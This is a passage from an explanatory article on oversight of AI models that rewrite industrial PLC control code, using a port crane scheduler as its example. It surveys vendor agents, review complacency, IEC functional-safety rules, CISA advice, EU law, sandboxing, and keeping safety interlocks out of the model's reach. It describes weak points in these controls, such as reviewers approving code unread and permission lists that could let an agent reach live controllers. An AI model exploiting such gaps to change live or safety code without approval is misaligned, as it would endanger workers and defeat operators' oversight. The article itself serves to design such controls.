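Approval is more useful for checking the trial's assumptions. When the port's simulator wrongly removed crane 4 from the rail, the automatic checks accepted the faulty revision and rejected the correct one. Anyone who had looked at the quay that morning would have known the crane was still there. An engineer can also settle questions the specification leaves open.

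The German company WAGO sells a chat assistant that writes PLC code. In the product's manual, WAGO (2026) warns that the output may contain errors, advises customers to test all of it before productive use, and makes the installer or operator responsible for the safety of the installation. These terms give an operator good reason to want a person who can refuse a change.

### How well do people review?

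People tend to check automation less when it is reliable, especially when other work competes for their attention. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found this in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people programming tasks with security risks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used a model that is now very old, and the participants were writing code, not approving a finished change. It is unclear what share of faults control engineers would catch when reviewing AI-written PLC code, because measurements are hard to find.

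That share strongly affects how many faulty functions enter the library. The earlier gate admits 64 functions, four of them faulty. If an engineer reviews all 64, catches half of the faulty ones and rejects no sound ones, 3.2% of the functions that enter the library are still faulty. To get below the 1% limit from the earlier example, the engineer would have to catch about 85% of the faults that the trial missed, and those are likely to be harder to see.

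The engineer in this example sees 15 sound functions for every faulty one, so approving everything without reading it would be right 94% of the time. A better gate makes approving code unread more tempting because faults become even rarer.

A port can measure the problem by slipping functions with known faults into the queue and counting how many the engineer rejects. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The planted functions must have no route into the live library.

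The port can also show the engineer what the code does. The new line in `assign_cranes` looks harmless, but a list of cases where the old and new versions assign different cranes would include the big ship with cranes 5, 6 and 3. The fault is easy to see if the list is shown beside a picture of the rail, with crane 4 between cranes 3 and 5.

### What the makers of PLC tools claim

Siemens launched its Eigen Engineering Agent in April 2026. The agent works inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, it writes code in ladder diagram and SCL, the company's version of Structured Text. It also creates test routines, fixes compile errors and "validates its own work", so engineers review code they would otherwise have written. In Tech Briefs' *Agentic AI Moves from Hype to Reality in Automation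 Engineering*, a Siemens product manager compares the agent to a junior programmer.

It is hard to tell what the validation covers. Siemens describes the agent checking its output against the project's standards, and Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent*, the product page, lists style-guide checks and generated test logic. A style check can't find a fault like the one in Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, an engineering blog's account of setting up a trial of the agent:

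```
Run := Start AND Stop;        (* planted fault *)
Run := Start AND NOT Stop;    (* intended logic *)
```

Both lines compile and follow the same naming rules, but the first runs the motor only while the start and stop signals are both on. A good test would catch this, provided the agent wrote the test from the requirement and not from the code. Antomatix also reports that Siemens doesn't guarantee the correctness of generated PLC code and tells engineers to check it.

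In April 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) presented a workflow for testing AI-assisted control logic before deployment. AI helps to write the logic in FactoryTalk Design Studio, then a digital twin in the company's Emulate3D software runs it and sends the results back to the design software.

FactoryTalk Conductor, a separate product that Rockwell expects to start selling in the first quarter of 2027, coordinates AI agents across several engineering programs. Lagonsin (2026), in *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*, reports that at launch it will connect to Emulate3D and to Logix Echo, which emulates a controller. On December 3, 2026, Rockwell Automation announced a demonstration with the chipmaker NVIDIA in which the agents ran entirely offline. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) describes an agent writing PLC code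 on a local computer. It reports no published results for code quality or safety validation and no sign that the code went automatically to a live controller.

Conductor's agents run in a sandbox that blocks all access except to approved files, networks and equipment. The agents can't change their own permissions, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell Brings NVIDIA OpenShell Into Local Industrial AI Workflows* (2026). An engineer should therefore approve the list of permissions too, because adding a running controller to it may give an agent a way to change live code.

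Schneider Electric says its PLC Code Generation Copilot generates, explains and tests code inside the company's EcoStruxure Automation Expert software. Human experts review the logic and feed their corrections back, and the company says the result is "not autonomous AI coding".

The makers' claims, as of late 2026, come to this:

| Product | Tests its own code? | Test environment | Can write to a running controller? |
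|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen Engineering Agent | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| FactoryTalk Conductor | Meant to support simulation and testing | Planned links to an emulated controller and a digital twin | Not shown in the demonstration |
| PLC Code Generation Copilot | Yes | Inside the engineering software, with no further details | Not stated |
| WAGO PLC Agent | Not stated; the customer should test | Left to the customer | Not stated; answers appear in a chat window |

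All four products help engineers write programs. None of the makers describes a system that, like MAFIG, revises its own code during operation. The makers' figures are mostly about productivity. Siemens claims that work gets done two to five times as fast and with up to 80% better "solution quality", but it doesn't define quality. None of the four companies gives a rate of false acceptances.

### Changing a safety function under IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

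IEC 61508, the standard that sets target failure rates for safety functions, also governs changes to their software. Before changing the port's collision interlock, for example, an engineer has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Write a request that describes the change, the reason for it and the hazards it could affect.
2. Analyze the impact on safety, including the effect on other parts of the software.
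3. Get authorization, which depends on the result of that analysis.
4. Go back to the earliest stage of development that the change affects, and repeat the work from there.
5. Verify the changed modules again. At higher safety integrity levels, the standard also highly recommends verifying every affected module and validating the whole system again.
6. Record the change, the test results and the new version.

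IEC 61511 applies the same approach to safety systems in process plants. Work on a change can't begin without authorization, and the plant should inform and train the people the change affects.

None of this can be done in a third of a second, but the impact analysis is worth copying even for ordinary scheduling code. With one, the engineer would have asked what else in `assign_cranes` uses the list of cranes, which would have led to the obstacle test.

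IEC 61508 also sorts the tools that engineers use to develop safety software into three classes. A text editor is T1 because its output can't end up in the running program. A test tool is T2 because it could fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. A compiler is T3 because its output becomes part of the running program. Engineers need evidence that a T3 tool does what its specification or manual describes. This evidence can come from a record of successful use, validation or both. Without it, they have to control the effects of the tool's errors.

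A language model that writes safety code would naturally belong in class T3, and one that writes the tests in T2. Such a model is hard to qualify the way a compiler is, because it has no exact specification of the code it should produce for each request. It may also give different answers to the same request, and a supplier can replace a hosted model at any time. It is more practical to treat the model like a human programmer and verify all of its code as fully as handwritten code. The engineers then base their evidence on the code and can't use confidence in the tool to justify less verification.

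These classes apply only to tools that can't influence the safety system while it is running. The standard treats any other tool as part of the safety system. A model that rewrites a live safety function would therefore have to meet the safety requirements, as would the function.

ISO and IEC have also published a report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop one, and AI outside the safety function that could affect it indirectly. If engineers separate the AI well enough to rule out any effect, it goes into a further category with the fewest demands. The report gives guidance, not requirements. ISO and IEC have been preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to build on it.

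### What do governments advise?

On December 3, 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the US and its Australian counterpart, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems.

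CISA and its partners don't rule out AI that actively updates control logic, but they advise operators to build in points at which a person can intervene. An unsafe value, a conflicting reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger such an intervention. At the port, a missing position signal from crane 4 could stop automatic admission until somebody has checked the quay.

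The guidance also recommends testing in stages much like those described earlier, with tests in production last. Operators should set thresholds at which the system returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also log the AI under its own identity, which would let the port distinguish a model's change from an engineer's.

CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. This is a problem for any plan whose last step is to call the dispatcher. A dispatcher who hasn't assigned cranes manually for two years will be slow and may make mistakes, so the port should have dispatchers practice assigning them by hand.

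The guidance is voluntary. The agencies note that current international technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, so operators can't simply follow those instead.

### EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from January 20, 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, so a manufacturer can't approve them alone.

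The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must keep a record of each safety software version for five years after its upload.

The wording most clearly fits a neural network that keeps learning in use. It may not cover a safety function that stays fixed until a language model rewrites it as ordinary code. A manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that possible gap, since the general safety requirements would still apply.

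Under the regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, including its operator, can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A modification is substantial if it is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan, and it creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk enough to need new protection. An operator who lets a model rewrite a crane's motion control could therefore become the crane's legal manufacturer.

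The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, including oversight by people who are aware that they may rely too much on a machine's output. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not port operations. The duties therefore probably don't apply to a berth planner, but they might apply to AI that acts as a safety component in a waterworks.

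### Keeping the limits out of the model's reach

The usual way to reconcile changing code with these rules is to let generated code look for better ways to run the plant while a separate safety system, which the code can't change, keeps the plant within its limits. At the port, `assign_cranes` chooses the cranes and the interlock prevents collisions. In a reactor, generated code might choose a temperature setpoint between 60 and 80°C, while a safety controller with its own sensor shuts off the heat at 95°C.

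Under IEC 61511, ordinary control software that can interfere with a safety function has to meet the same requirements as the safety system. If the model's functions could write to the interlock's memory, the port would have trouble arguing that they were only scheduling code. Keeping the functions separate from the interlock therefore also saves the port a great deal of work in meeting those requirements.

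The approval has to cover more than the code. If the scheduler and the interlock both rely on crane 4's position sensor, a failure of that sensor can give both the wrong position. A shared password could also let the model reach the interlock through the engineering software.

A safety system also protects only against the hazards engineers designed it for. The collision interlock, for example, doesn't prevent a slow schedule. Somebody still has to decide how much of that kind of harm the port will accept from code nobody has read.

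### Approving a range of changes in advance

Engineers could approve a range of changes once and let the gate admit anything within it. Medical regulation has a precedent. In the US, the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan that describes future changes, the method for testing them and their likely effects. If the Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider set them out in the original assessment.

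The port's version might look like this:

| Change | Who admits it |
|---|---|
| A parameter within its approved range | The gate |
| New code for `assign_cranes`, with fixed code checking every answer | The gate, for 12 hours, after which an engineer must confirm it |
| Code that needs a new input or changes several functions at once | An engineer, before use |
| The constraints, the checking program or the trial | Two engineers, before use |
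| The collision interlock | Engineers, through the full safety procedure, with no access for the model |

For the second row, the engineers analyze the impact of every function the model could write, including bad ones. They can do this only because the sandbox limits what the code can reach and the fixed check limits what its answers can do. They have time to examine the sandbox and the check before any emergency.

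The approval should also state the conditions it depends on. For example, it might hold only while the port knows the position of every crane and no more than one has failed. If a second crane failed, automatic admission would stop until an engineer had considered the new situation.

The 12-hour limit reduces exposure to a fault the trial missed. If big ships berth at the right end once every six days on average, at random times, the chance that one arrives is about 8% within 12 hours and 63% within six days. The engineer may still approve the faulty function the next morning, but will have had time to look at the quay and the list of changed decisions.

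The port also has to decide what happens if nobody confirms the function in time. Version 1 has its own fault, so the dispatcher should assign cranes by hand, or set crane 4's `busy` flag before version 1 goes back into use.

This arrangement doesn't extend well to safety functions, because IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis and renewed verification for each change to their software. A safety function could instead choose among versions that have already passed both steps, much as AKTS chooses among schedulers that Linux has already checked. Engineers would also have to validate the logic that makes the choice, and the system would still have to stop safely in any emergency the prepared versions don't cover.
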